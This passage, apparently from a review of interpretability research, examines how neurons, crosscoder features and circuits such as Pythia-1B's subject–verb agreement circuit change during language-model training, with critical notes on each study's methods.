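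Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE keeps reinforcing a stable core of neurons. As further evidence, they report that 1% of its neurons receive 48.9% of all increases in importance, compared with 26.4% in OLMo. But they select the 1% with the largest increases separately at each checkpoint, so the figure measures how concentrated the increases are, not whether the same neurons receive them each time.

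### Is the difference due to the experts?

A mixture-of-experts model could produce stable lists even if its neurons were no more stable than OLMo's, because a neuron can contribute to a fact only if the router selects its expert. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 906 prompts went through the same eight experts in each layer. Only an eighth of the neurons, about 131,000, could appear on the list. Two random lists drawn from them would share 8% of their members, which would raise the chance level for the Jaccard score from 0.5% to 4.2%. That is still far below 44.2%, but stable routing can increase the overlap. Comparing only neurons in experts that the router selects at both checkpoints would separate the effect of stable routing from that of stable neurons.

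OLMoE's training text also contained more code and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. The model has half as many layers, uses about 1.3 billion parameters per token instead of 7 billion, and trained for twice as many steps. With only one run of each model, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts.

Measurement noise could also explain some of the turnover in the list. If many neurons in OLMo have scores near the cutoff, small changes in those scores will replace much of the list. Computing a separate list from each half of the facts at a single checkpoint, then comparing the two, would show how much overlap is achievable when the model hasn't changed.

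The masking experiment suggests that the neurons on OLMo's list matter. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Removing the top 1% of feed-forward neurons lowered this score by an average of 96% in OLMo and 35% in OLMoE. Removing the ten most important attention heads, which are 1% of OLMo's heads and 4% of OLMoE's, lowered it by 50% in OLMo and 9% in OLMoE.

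OLMo's answers therefore depended almost entirely on a group of neurons whose membership kept changing. This is evidence against the idea that a neuron keeps its role because the rest of the model relies on it. The model may rely on a group while individual neurons in it lose their roles, since other neurons can gradually take over their share. *Representational drift in a code model* describes similar turnover among neurons that respond to Python grammar. The evidence from OLMo would be stronger with a control that removes random neurons, because losing any 3,500 neurons might damage prediction in general. A neuron that drops off the list may also matter only slightly less than before.

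### How a crosscoder follows features

A model's internal concepts can stay the same even when many of the neurons that contribute to them change. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.1 to the same direction in the running state, and later layers use the total. If five of them stop and five others start adding 0.1 each, the total is still 1.0. A researcher would detect this turnover by tracking individual neurons, but not by tracking the direction.

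A sparse autoencoder can find such directions, which researchers call features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied autoencoders across checkpoints and found that concepts from several subject areas emerged at clear points in training. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching features between separately trained autoencoders is error-prone.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. It reads the running state **a** that each checkpoint *t* produces for the same token, and computes one activation for each feature *i*:

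*f*ᵢ = σ(sum over *t* of **e**ᵢₜ · **a**ₜ + *b*ᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢₜ is a learned input vector, *b*ᵢ is a bias, and σ sets low values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's state from the shared activations, using a separate output vector **d**ᵢₜ for every feature and checkpoint:

reconstruction of **a**ₜ = sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢₜ + a constant vector

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with *f*ᵢ|**d**ᵢₜ|. If a feature doesn't exist at a checkpoint, a long output vector there increases both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length of **d**ᵢₜ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*, and its direction gives the feature's direction in the running state. *Learning to Read Out* applies the same idea to the unembedding matrix to follow how groups of tokens move together during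 training.

### When features form and how long they last

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. They found two main kinds of feature. Some were present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times after that. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually.

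The turning point came at about the same step in two further Pythia-160M runs. It also came around step 1,000 in one of Stanford's five GPT-2 Small runs, about 99,000 steps before the first checkpoint in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*.

To measure how long features last, Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which the length of a feature's output vector exceeded 0.3. Most features that formed during training were above this threshold at more than 60% of checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, or 66%. If the 60% refers to all 32 checkpoints, most of these features lasted almost until the end of training.

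The crosscoder's design affects this result. It gives each feature a single activation per token, shared across all checkpoints, so by definition a feature always responds to the same text. If a detector of one plural noun gradually broadened to detect all plural nouns, the crosscoder could only represent the change as one feature fading and another emerging.

Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. With larger dictionaries, the crosscoder divided the same concept into more features with successive lifetimes, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A feature's lifetime therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher allows. Ge and colleagues say that this splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

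Splitting may also explain why most induction features seem to appear later than induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens, which is about step 2,400 in Pythia. Ge and colleagues, however, date most induction features in Pythia-6.9B to between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The model may have had the ability all along while one feature for it replaced another. Features that record the previous token appeared earlier, at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. More generally, features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features.

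Features also changed direction. For most of them, the direction after step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to the direction before it. These features then rotated slowly but stayed recognisably similar to their direction soon after that step. A feature can thus persist even though the neurons that write to it have to change their output weights or be replaced by other neurons.

Even among learned features, the one that contributes most to a task can change during training. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" despite the phrase between them. Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase or its end. Three of these later features then alternated as the largest contributor to the correct verb. Tracking features instead of neurons may reduce the apparent turnover,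 but it doesn't eliminate it.

### Changes after accuracy levels off

*Crosscoding Through Time* asks when features matter for subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much zeroing it would favour the wrong verb, then divided the size of this effect by its total over the three checkpoints:

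RelIEₜ = |effectₜ| / (|effect₁| + |effect₂| + |effect₃|)

A feature with scores of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 mattered equally at all three, while one with 0, 0 and 1 mattered only at the end.

| Text that activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or within a longer word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
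| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Of the 100 features with the largest effects, most of the top ones mattered at both the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints. Many others mattered almost exclusively at one checkpoint, so the model kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had stopped improving. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical classes.

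The scores show how a feature's effect is divided among the checkpoints but not how large that effect is, so a feature that barely matters can have the same scores as a crucial one. Because the study used only three checkpoints, a feature specific to the last could have formed at any time in the preceding 282 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee a causal effect.

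They repeated the analysis on a BLOOM model with about 1 billion parameters. At 6 billion tokens, it had a main-verb feature that worked only in English, but its feature for "boss" already worked in five languages. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap in each language's ten most important agreement features dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose clearly by 341 billion. In the smaller BLOOM-560M, Riemenschneider and Frank found that most of the convergence between languages happened before 52 billion tokens. The neurons they studied represented word meanings, so grammar may converge later. The overlap was also measured on only ten features per language, so one or two features can change the result.

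### Neurons or combinations of neurons

The case for following combinations of neurons became stronger in October 2026. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) asked whether a network keeps two functions separate. They transformed a layer's activations **h** into **z** = *Q***h** and looked for a separate block of entries in **z** for each function. If *Q* can only reorder entries, separate blocks exist only when the functions use different units. If *Q* can be a rotation, each function can use every unit, as long as the two functions occupy directions at right angles. If *Q* can be any invertible matrix, the directions don't have to be at right angles.

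They tested this in small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, by removing one block and checking whether only the corresponding task suffered. Their index of selective damage is 0 when the two functions can't be damaged separately. In networks with tanh activations, the index was 0.00 for single units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general transformation. In networks with softplus, it was 0.59 for single units. Softplus is closer in shape than tanh to the GeLU in Pythia's neurons, so the tanh result may not carry over to neurons in language models.

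For language models, they trained *Q* to separate grammar from meaning, then used each block to find sentences with the same structure or the same meaning as a given one. The score is (matches found by the right block − matches found by the wrong block) / (matches found by the right block). The results below are for Pythia-410M according to the table's caption, though the text names GPT-2 XL:

| Allowed transformation | Grammar | Meaning |
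|---|---|---|
| Reordering only | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

This test involves no ablation, so it shows that the information is separable but not that the model uses it separately. Saha and colleagues also do not establish how the blocks change during training. The units they reordered appear to be entries of the running state, averaged over a sentence, rather than feed-forward neurons.

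That distinction is central to the best defence of neurons, published nine months earlier. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that previous comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the output of a feed-forward layer, after its neurons' contributions are added together. The activation function applies to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, but nothing similar encourages them to align with the entries of the layer's output.

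They measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. They kept a chosen set of units intact, mean-ablated all the others of the same kind and recorded how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (preference with the set intact − preference with all ablated) / (normal preference − preference with all ablated)

A faithfulness score of 1 means the chosen set fully accounts for the preference. For the same result, a set of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than a set of output entries. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, making the set as compact as sets of sparse autoencoder features.

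A single neuron can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues add that learned features reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly and take extra computation to apply across training, whereas neurons are already part of every checkpoint.

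Their results are for finished models, and a task can depend on a few neurons without depending on the same ones throughout training. OLMo's recall of facts depended heavily on 1% of its neurons at each checkpoint, but mostly on different ones each time. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes agreement circuits that keep changing while accuracy stays level. Ge and colleagues took their agreement sentences from the same collection as Arora and colleagues, so researchers could use those sentences to rank both neurons and crosscoder features by importance at every Pythia checkpoint and compare how fast the two rankings change.

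Whether it is better to track neurons or learned features may depend on the role being studied. In Pythia-70M, one neuron carries much of the German signal, and Quirke and colleagues could follow it through training by its index. The trigram circuits that came to depend on that neuron don't correspond to individual neurons, so tracing how they formed would probably require something like a crosscoder.

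## October 2026: a grammar circuit that changes while accuracy stays level

Models learn subject–verb agreement early, and their accuracy then hardly changes, so better performance can't explain later changes in the neurons that handle agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev, Pimentel and Mahowald tracked the agreement circuit during training in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M, nine of them from PolyPythias. The circuits typically shrank from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen or fewer. In Pythia-1B, a different attention head also took over carrying the subject's number to the verb.

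### The agreement gap

A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". To do this, it has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural despite the noun in between. Yao and colleagues generated sentences of this form, such as "The guard near the doctors", from 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. They used 400 sentence pairs to find the relevant components and another 192 to test them.

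A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb in both sentences. At steps 256 and 512 the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs and the median Pythia-410M run on 96.9%. By the end of training these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1B's remaining errors were in sentences where the other noun differed in number from the subject.

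To measure the strength of the preference, the researchers used the agreement gap:

*G* = average of ln[*p*(verb that fits the original sentence) / *p*(verb that fits its counterpart)]

For Pythia-1B, the gap on original sentences was 3.21 at step 2,000 and 3.48 at the end of training. A gap of 3.48 means the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. On the counterpart sentences, where the subject has the other number, the final gap was −3.48.

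### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary to the extent that mean ablation closes the gap:

necessity = (*G*_original − *G*_ablated) / *G*_original

The replacement value is an average over singular and plural subjects, so it removes the information about number without supplying the wrong number. To measure sufficiency, the researchers instead gave the component the activation it has on the counterpart sentence:

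sufficiency = (*G*_original − *G*_swapped) / (*G*_original − *G*_counterpart)

For example, they tested a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in the final Pythia-1B. Ablating it lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping its activations changed the gap to −2.29, so the model now ranked the wrong verb above the correct one. Its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

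The two measures would agree exactly if the gap were the sum of the components' contributions. Ablating a component that supplied a share *s* of the gap would reduce it from *G* to (1 − *s*)*G*, swapping the component would reduce it to (1 − 2*s*)*G*, and both formulas would return *s*. If *s* were 50%, ablation would halve the gap and a swap would reduce it to zero.

### Finding the smallest set of neurons

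Pythia-1B has 131,072 neurons, far too many to test in every combination. Yao and colleagues therefore ranked them with RelP, the attribution method that Arora and colleagues had used to find compact circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the slope of the gap with respect to that activation:

score = average of *a* × ∂*G*/∂*a*

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 scores 0.2, which is an estimate of how much it adds to the gap. In the real model, the slope may not hold for more than a tiny change in activation. RelP therefore calculates the slope on a copy of the model that is linear around the input. The copy fixes the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalising steps and the factor Φ(*z*) in each GeLU at their values for that input.

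The researchers also excluded effects that pass through other feed-forward layers, so the scores may understate the influence of some neurons. When they included these effects, 42 of the top 50 neurons were the same.

The ranking only proposes candidates. At each checkpoint, the researchers ablated and swapped the top *k* neurons at the subject's position as a group, and looked for the smallest group that passed both tests:

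*k*₅₀ = smallest *k* for which necessity and sufficiency are both at least 50%

They tested only group sizes that are powers of two and estimated the values in between. For instance, if 16 neurons reached 45% and 32 reached 60%, *k*₅₀ would be about 20.

### From hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
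| Pythia-410M, median of eight ordinary runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In Pythia-1B, the set had stopped shrinking by step 18,000, 13% of the way through training, and then grew a little. In two of the ordinary Pythia-410M runs, the set was also larger at the end of training than at step 50,000, up from 23 neurons to 48 in one and from 36 to 58 in the other. The circuit therefore shrinks early and then levels off, with some fluctuation.

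A less reliable ranking at early checkpoints could have inflated the first figures, since it takes more neurons to reach 50% when the ranking is poor. But the scores also became more concentrated. The largest score at the subject's position rose from 0.05 at step 2,000 to 0.40 at the end, while the gap barely changed.

The small sets kept most of their neurons as training continued. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 had already been in it at step 8,000, 20 were still there at step 50,000, and 18 remained at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, the list of neurons that contributed most to known facts kept at most 19% of its members from one checkpoint to the next, though that much longer list probably included more neurons close to the cutoff.

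Most of the 555 neurons from step 2,000 had left the set by step 5,000. The German detectors in Pythia-70M also had many early candidates, few of which lasted. But a neuron that leaves the set may still contribute to agreement. If a few neurons grow strong enough to reach 50% by themselves, the others drop out even if they contribute as much as before.

Van der Wal and colleagues had identified two runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers because of their unusual accuracy at the end of training. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. In both, *k*₅₀ rebounded when the loss spiked. Seed 3's spike came at about step 83,000 and didn't harm agreement, yet none of its 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. Seed 4 lost much of its ability at about step 123,000 and had to relearn agreement. Its final 255 neurons included only one of the earlier 35.

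These two runs show that a severe enough disturbance to training can make a neuron lose its role even when the model relies on it. Seed 4 also suggests that agreement starts out spread over many neurons no matter when in training a model learns it.

### The signal moves to another head

Only attention heads can move the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, three heads did most of this work. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency:

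| Head | Step 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15H7 | 43% | 49% | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| L15H2 | 48% | 31% | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| L13H7 | under 2% | under 4% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

To see whether the neurons followed, Yao and colleagues swapped one neuron's activation at a time, then repeated the swap while holding fixed what a particular head received from that neuron's position. The difference between the two results is the part of the neuron's effect that passes through that head. Early in training, the effects of the top-ranked neurons passed mainly through L15H7. Later they passed through both heads, and by the end mainly through L13H7. Because the top 32 neurons at each position were chosen afresh for every checkpoint, new neurons could account for some of the shift. But the sets overlapped heavily,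 which suggests that many neurons stayed in the top 32 while their effects shifted to a different head.

This could happen without any change in the neurons, because every later head can read their output from the running state. L13H7 may have learned to use a signal that was already there. Comparing the neurons' output weights at steps 2,000 and 143,000 would help show how much the neurons changed.

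The architecture may explain the move. L15 is the last layer of Pythia-1B, and its heads and neurons run in parallel, so no neuron can process what L15H7 adds to the state, whereas the output of L13H7 passes through two more layers of neurons. These neurons became more important, as the largest RelP score at the verb's position rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training.

Three Pythia-410M runs also had their leading head in the last layer at step 2,000. In two of them, a head in an earlier layer later became the leading one. The exception was seed 3, which had a loss spike. These results fit the explanation, but four runs are too few to establish it.

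Rerouting was also less common than shrinking. The leading head changed in only four of the eight ordinary Pythia-410M runs, though in every run at least one of the top three heads differed between step 2,000 and the end. The other four runs still finished with small sets of 6 to 29 neurons, so a circuit can shrink while keeping the same leading head.

The German neuron, L3N669, was already good at detecting German when later layers began to rely on it to predict trigrams, forming a second-order circuit. The agreement neurons, by contrast, were already used for the same task before a different head began to carry their signal. In both cases, a neuron's selectivity and the model's accuracy could stay much the same while the neuron's connections to the rest of the model changed.

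### What the final circuit contains and omits

Yao and colleagues assembled the circuit in the worked case partly by hand for the final Pythia-1B. They combined neurons that had high RelP scores with a few found using another method, then removed three that made almost no difference.

Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject's position, in layers L1 to L12. They respond to plural nouns and stay near zero on singular nouns and other kinds of word. Neuron 5060 in L9, for example, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and −0.11 on singular ones. The model therefore appears to mark plurals and treat singular as the default, which would fit its early preference for singular verbs.

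L13H7 then carries the grammatical number to the verb's position. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement. Eight neurons in L14 and L15 then adjust the verb at that position. Three promote the correct form and five suppress it. Ablating those five widens the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by 25%. It is unclear why the model has them.

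L13H7 and the 18 neurons together are 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. L13H7 with every neuron at the same positions and layers, over 6,000 times as many neurons, scores only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%. But L13H7 alone scores 67% and 68%, so the 18 neurons add only 11 and 15 percentage points. These gains understate the contribution of the ten neurons at the subject's position, because ablating the head also blocks whatever they send through it.

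Better evidence for the circuit's neurons comes from replacing the activations of all the other neurons in the same places with their activations from unrelated sentences. The gap stayed between 3.5 and 3.7, whether or not the subject of the unrelated sentence matched the original subject in grammatical number. The neurons outside the circuit therefore add little information about number.

The circuit leaves out L15H2, which still carries some of the signal, and the neurons at the preposition. By the end of training, L13H7 also received information about number from the preposition's position. This information had about half the effect of what it received directly from the subject. The circuit also leaves out the first-layer neurons, which may create the representation of number that it passes on. Ablating them raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats.

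The circuit worked about as well on sentences with relative clauses, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency dropped to 42%, compared with at least 81% for the other variations on the original pattern. The neurons that adjust the verb may work properly only right after a noun.

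### Other circuits followed through training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reported in 2024 that a model can replace the parts of a circuit without changing its method. Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman followed circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They examined the method only on a naming task, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

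In Pythia-160M, head L4H6 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance stayed level because other heads performed the same function. The circuit works in three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. Once the circuit had formed, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the possible effect at each step.

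The agreement circuit fits this account only roughly. Throughout training, neurons detect the grammatical number and a head carries it to the verb, but the neurons that later adjust the verb look like an additional step. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuit size fluctuated without a clear pattern. They counted each feed-forward layer as one component, so they couldn't have detected a fall from 555 neurons to 31.

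A bracket-matching task gives a closer parallel. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) looked for the components that Pythia-1B uses to choose the right closing bracket. Recovering 80% of the model's preference for the right bracket took 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end of training. Attention heads also exchanged roles. For example, removing head L7H4 weakened the preference at step 1,000 but strengthened it at step 32,000.

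The evidence on semantic roles is weaker. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compares prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which should end with a place like "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which should end with an instrument like "truck". It reports that 20 components account for 89–92% of the circuit's importance in the final Pythia-1B. But these circuits contain only 31 to 36 components, so 20 would account for roughly 60% even if all were equally important.

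Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits develop gradually because their estimates of when a sudden change might have occurred are very uncertain, but noisy data would make them uncertain too. They also say that a circuit's structure settles before the model depends on it, but their dates mostly show the reverse. The model began to depend on the instrument circuit at step 32, and the circuit's structure settled at step 128. For the circuit that handles expressions of time, the steps were 512 and 5,000.

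Circuits made of whole layers and heads also need a comparison with random components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing a random tenth of OLMo-2-1B's components hurt performance on one task as much as removing a circuit of the same size.

The order in which a model's parts develop can make it temporarily worse at the naming task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in only 32% of sentences at step 2,000, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine further runs they checked.

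Some heads had already learned to copy the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages made the model's preference more accurate. The head that later suppresses that name had barely formed. It gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then put this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the model's preference moved 35% of the way to its final value. The same operation moved the preference 68% of the way in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The late development of this one head therefore explains a good part of the early failure, but the researchers don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies the wrong name, or the training data may determine the order.

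### Is the early circuit a scaffold?

Yao and colleagues have not established why the agreement circuit shrinks or reroutes. They conjecture that the early circuit forms partly by chance from features that happen to help with agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

The neurons' history is compatible with the early circuit being a scaffold for the later one. Of the 83 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 5,000, 70 were already in the set at step 2,000, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But the overlap would be just as large if the strongest neurons had kept growing without ever depending on the others. If the early circuit is a scaffold, the later one should fail to form without it, or at least form more slowly.

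The early circuit could also hold the later one back. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model only has to choose between two verb forms. The probability of the correct one is then *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*G*)), and the benefit of widening the gap slightly is

−∂*L*/∂*G* = 1 − *p*

This is 0.5 when the model is guessing and 0.039 when the gap is 3.21, as it was at step 2,000. The success of the L15 heads would therefore have reduced the training pressure to develop L13H7 to about a thirteenth. But these heads also maintained the pressure on neurons at the subject's position to signal number, which may have made it easier for L13H7 to learn to use that signal.

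One way to test which effect is stronger would be to continue training from step 2,000 with the outputs of L15H7 and L15H2 fixed at their averages. L13H7 should take over sooner if the old heads mainly hold it back, and later or not at all if it needs them to maintain the neurons' signal. A control run with unrelated heads fixed in the same way would show how much of any delay comes from general damage to the model.

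Transplanting a head, as Dahiya and Blondin did, would take less compute as a first step because it needs no training. If L13H7's final weights work well in the model from step 2,000, the neurons were already supplying a signal the final head could use. If they don't, the neurons or other parts of the model must also have changed.

Another way to intervene is to change the training data. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes a method for choosing examples that make a circuit form earlier. If the scaffold conjecture is right, using a similar method to make the early agreement circuit form earlier should also make the smaller circuit form earlier. Any of these experiments would need several seeds, because the leading head changed in only half of the ordinary Pythia-410M runs.

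## November 2026: the neurons for a piece of Python grammar keep changing

After the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B had shrunk to a few dozen neurons, most of those neurons stayed in it until the end of training. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Piotr Wilam looked for similar stability in OpenCoder-1.5B, a public model that writes code. He followed the neurons that respond to 169 constructs, which are named pieces of Python such as the "for" loop or the built-in function "len". Before looking at the data, he predicted that the neurons for most constructs would stop changing at some point in training. He found no such point for any construct.

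OpenCoder trained on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Pythia, at 4.19 million tokens per step. Wilam used 35 checkpoints. The first twenty are 1,000 steps apart and end at step 20,000 (84 billion tokens), 4% of the way through training. Each later checkpoint was saved after roughly 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before. The learning rate stayed constant after a 2,000-step warm-up, whereas Pythia's fell for almost the whole run.

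### Finding a construct's carriers

OpenCoder has 147,456 neurons, 6,144 in each of 24 layers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the running state, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation on a "for" loop also depends on things other than the loop, including the variable names, the length of the program and the word "for" itself.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a way to separate the loop from the rest of the prompt. For each construct, a program places eight basic versions in 90 different surroundings each, producing 720 prompts. Names, nesting and neighbouring code appear about as often as in 253,398 public Python files. Another 720 prompts contain the same word outside its role, such as "for" in a comment. A third set, of ordinary code, shows how each neuron normally behaves.

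Wilam reads each neuron's activation *a* at the construct's first token and restates it as

*z* = (*a* − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position, such as a keyword near the end of a prompt. The neuron's response to the construct is then

response = (average *z* in the construct's role) − (average *z* outside it)

In an invented example, a neuron's activation has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If it averages 1.0 on "for" loops and 0.5 on "for" in comments, the two values of *z* are 3.0 and 0.5, and the neuron's response is 2.5. A neuron that detects only the word "for" would have a response near zero.

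The construct's carrier set is the 5% of neurons with the largest responses, or 7,373 neurons. The set is always this size, no matter how many neurons the model needs for the construct.

To measure noise, Wilam generated both sets of prompts twice, with the same eight basic versions but new surroundings. In a trained model, the carrier sets from the two draws typically overlap by 84%, so about 16% of a carrier set depends on incidental details of the prompts. Wilam subtracts this from every change between checkpoints. The overlap is 28% in an untrained model, and two random sets would overlap by 5%.

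Which neurons count as carriers also depends on how finely Wilam divides positions into kinds. With coarser divisions, the carrier sets overlapped the original ones by only 73% to 87%. Any particular list of neurons is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the rate at which the lists change is more robust. When he ignored how far into the prompt a token came, turnover changed by at most half a percentage point.

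### Loss, reliance and membership

For 16 of the constructs, the grammar determines or strongly limits the next token at certain positions. After "for x in y", for example, Python requires a colon. Wilam measured 24 series of losses at such positions. Between 4.19 billion and 84 billion tokens of training, the loss fell in 15 series. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed level in 20, rose in four and fell in none.

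Where the grammar forces a single token, the loss levelled off at around 0.09 nats. After "for x", where it allows several, the loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats, close to the 0.571 that no model could avoid because the prompts vary. But when a loop reused its own variable, the loss was still 2.5 nats at the end of training, far above what is achievable.

To find out how much the model relies on the carriers, Wilam set them all to zero and compared the rise in loss with the average rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. The table gives the median over the 16 constructs:

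| Tokens seen | Extra loss from removing the carriers | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

The largest effect was for "try", which introduces code that might fail. Removing its carriers increased the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set did, which makes the correct token about 380 times less likely.

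The pattern resembles the growing dependence on the German neuron in Pythia-70M, but the evidence for growth after the loss levelled off is weaker here. That evidence is the rise from 0.25 to 0.40 nats, and the intervals around those values overlap almost completely. Wilam also counted the constructs whose carriers did more damage than any of 320 random sets. That number rose from two to eight by 84 billion tokens and was still eight at the end.

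Random sets of neurons are also a lenient comparison, because removing the "for" carriers may damage the prediction of Python in general. Many neurons carry several constructs, and the "for" carriers are up to five times as common among the most widely shared neurons as in the model overall. A stricter test would remove the carriers of another construct and measure the loss at the same "for" positions, to show how much of the damage is specific to loops.

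Membership never settled. Turnover is the share of a carrier set that has left by a later checkpoint, and the table gives the median over all 169 constructs after subtracting the 16 points of noise:

| Steps between the two checkpoints | Part of training | Turnover at the start of that part | At its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.19 to 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 | 84 billion tokens onwards | 40% | 30% |
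| 50,000–100,000 | 84 billion tokens onwards | 53% | 35% |

The change slows throughout training, though the first figure may be unusually high because the learning rate was still warming up. Even at the end of training, about 2,200 of the 7,373 neurons that carry a construct stop carrying it within 20,000 to 30,000 steps, not counting changes due to noise.

By the end, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still in the set, little more than the 13% that two different constructs typically share. Removing the old set from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish its effect from that of a random set.

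That conclusion applies to the median construct. For four of the 14 constructs tested, the old set did more damage than any of the 320 random sets, compared with about 0.04 such cases expected by chance. Some old carriers evidently still matter, though the current sets typically matter more.

### Departures and returns

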